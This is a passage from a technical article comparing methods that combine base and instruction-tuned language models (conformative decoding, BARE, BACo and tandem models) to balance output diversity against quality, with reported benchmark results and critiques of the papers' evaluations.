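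Human-text perplexity doesn't belong on this plot. It uses the model's unmodified probabilities on existing text, so changing the sampler doesn't affect it, as in the first two rows of the invented table. A higher temperature can make samples more diverse, but it doesn't restore the model's ability to predict human text.

### Conformative decoding

Since a base model offers diversity and its tuned version offers quality, using both may give a better curve than either alone. Conformative decoding, which *Mind the Gap* introduced, combines their probabilities at every token. The tuned model first selects its nucleus. Within that set, the sampler uses

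$$q(v)\propto p_{\text{tuned}}(v)^{\gamma}\,p_{\text{base}}(v)^{1-\gamma}$$

and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens 90%, 6% and 4%, and the base model gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. With $p=0.95$, only the first two remain. The tuned model alone would choose between them at about 94% to 6%, and the mixture with $\gamma=0.5$ chooses at about 79% to 21%. The third token stays excluded even though the base model favors it.

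If the tuned model puts more than 95% of its probability on one token, the base model has no influence. The method therefore has the least effect where the tuned model has narrowed most. Mixing before the cutoff raised diversity more in early trials, but often produced poor text.

With $\gamma=0.5$, within-prompt diversity increased modestly but significantly for four of the five model pairs, and precision against human stories held steady or rose slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity in tuning, the variety of word sequences within prompts fell. The paper states that a higher $\gamma$ would increase diversity, but in its formula a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the tuned model, which should reduce diversity.

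The method requires running both models for every token. The experiment compared it with ordinary sampling at only one setting, so it doesn't show whether a higher temperature would have achieved the same result with less computation.

### BARE

*BARE* (Base-Refine) generates training data by combining a base model and a tuned model through whole texts rather than probabilities. The base model writes a draft from three examples. The tuned model then rewrites the draft to correct errors and make it more realistic, but keeps its idea. The base model writes each draft independently, so it supplies the range of ideas.

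For school mathematics problems written by Llama 3.1 70B, the average similarity was 0.31 for the base model and 0.42 for the tuned model. After refinement, the distribution of similarities was almost the same as the base model's, and the realism score rose in every domain.

The researchers then trained a small model on 1,000 generated problems and tested it on 500 from GSM8K. To find out whether the base model mattered or just the second pass, they also had a tuned model write the drafts:

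| Refining model | Accuracy with base drafts | Accuracy with tuned drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 29.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.8% | 30.8% |

Base drafts worked better than tuned drafts with both refiners, although a gap of four or five points on 500 problems is only moderate evidence. The small model scored 21.8% before this training, so tuned drafts helped too. On two other tasks, BARE with the 70B Llama models did no better than data from the tuned model alone. It did better only with GPT-4o as the refiner.

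BARE generates every item twice. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) argues that BARE also requires memory for both models, and that its diversity cannot exceed the base model's. A researcher building a dataset can avoid holding both models in memory by generating all the drafts before loading the refiner. *Intent Factored Generation* instead uses one model to write a short plan at a high temperature and then the response at a lower one. On coding problems, this lowered first-attempt success from 18.7% to 16.5% but raised success within ten attempts from 26.4% to 30.2%.

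### Base-aligned model collaboration

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between the two models while writing a single response. Their method, BACo, works as follows:

1. The tuned model writes the first token.
2. At each word boundary, a rule called a router picks the model that writes the next word.
3. The best router picks the tuned model for punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, it picks the base model if that model's most probable token falls below a threshold, and the tuned model otherwise.
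4. The response can end only when the tuned model's most probable next token is the end marker.

Low confidence from the base model indicates that many continuations are plausible, so the router takes the next word from that model. When the threshold is higher, more words come from the base model. Varying the threshold traces out a trade-off curve, much as varying the temperature does.

Wang and colleagues compared curves on 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. Coverage is the area under a method's curve. Dominance is the share of the best achievable combinations, across all methods, that the method contributes. The averages over three datasets were:

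| Method | Word-based diversity: coverage | Dominance | Meaning-based diversity: coverage | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 13% | 0.10 | 16% |
| Tuned model | 0.27 | 49% | 0.10 | 29% |
| BACo | 0.45 | 25% | 0.36 | 41% |

BACo had the larger area on both word-based and meaning-based measures, but the tuned model contributed more of the best combinations on word-based diversity. Wang and colleagues attribute this to long, poor texts at high temperatures, which inflate word counts. This weakness in word-based measures also appeared with a router that switched at random. On NoveltyBench, its coverage was almost the same as the best router's on word-based measures (0.493 against 0.495) but lower on meaning-based ones (0.41 against 0.45).

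One of the two quality measures was perplexity under the tuned model, which favors text typical of that model, so the human ratings are useful. Four annotators gave BACo's answers on NoveltyBench an average quality of 4.0 out of 5, against 2.8 for the tuned model's, and judged BACo's set more diverse 79% of the time. However, the tuned model's automatic quality score was 5.9 in this comparison, against 7.6 at default settings in a preliminary test on one of the datasets. The comparison may therefore have used a higher temperature for the tuned model. If so, it doesn't show that people prefer BACo to the model's normal output.

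BACo took 22.9 seconds per response and used 29.2 GiB of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the tuned model alone. At high thresholds, its responses tended to end too early.

### Tandem models

In a tandem model, the base model samples several candidates, and a tuned model picks one and must copy it exactly. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, from September 2026, uses tandem models to imitate human participants in conversations, where a polished assistant reply would be wrong. In one version, the tuned model plans what the person would do next and picks the candidate that fits best. In the other, it picks the first candidate that meets a list of criteria.

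These rules can have very different effects on diversity. Suppose all candidates are acceptable, 20% are of one kind, and the tuned model picks one from each batch of five. If it always picks that kind when the batch contains one, that kind makes up 67% of the output, because $1-0.8^5=0.67$. If it picks the first acceptable candidate, the share stays at 20%. The second rule removes failures without changing the proportions of the good replies, as long as each batch contains at least one acceptable candidate.

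In the results below, the base version of Qwen3 14B wrote the replies and the tuned version selected among them. MAUVE measures how closely the replies as a whole match human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Conversations | Vendi: base | Tandem | Tuned | MAUVE: base | Tandem | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| WildChat | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
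| MultiWOZ (booking and travel) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The base models had higher Vendi scores than the tandem models in every comparison, although according to the abstract, tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity. The tandem models kept most of the base models' diversity. When the tuned model also wrote the candidates, the Vendi score on Reddit was only 3.1, so the diversity came from the base model.

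The evidence for better accuracy is mixed. On MultiWOZ, a tandem model with Mistral Small as the writer matched the human order of requests, answers and thanks more closely than any single model. Its MAUVE score was 0.87, compared with 0.67 for Mistral Small alone. With Qwen3 as the writer, the tandem model's MAUVE score was lower than that of either model alone. The computation required grows with the number of candidates, since the base model must generate every candidate and the tuned model must process it.

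The paper gives no perplexities for tandem models. Calculating the probability of a human reply would require summing over every set of candidates from which the tuned model might have picked it. BARE would require a similar sum over drafts. Conformative decoding defines a probability for each token, but its cutoff gives some human words a probability of zero, which makes perplexity on human text infinite. For these systems, a results table should report diversity and quality for the combined system, and scores on human text for the two original models.
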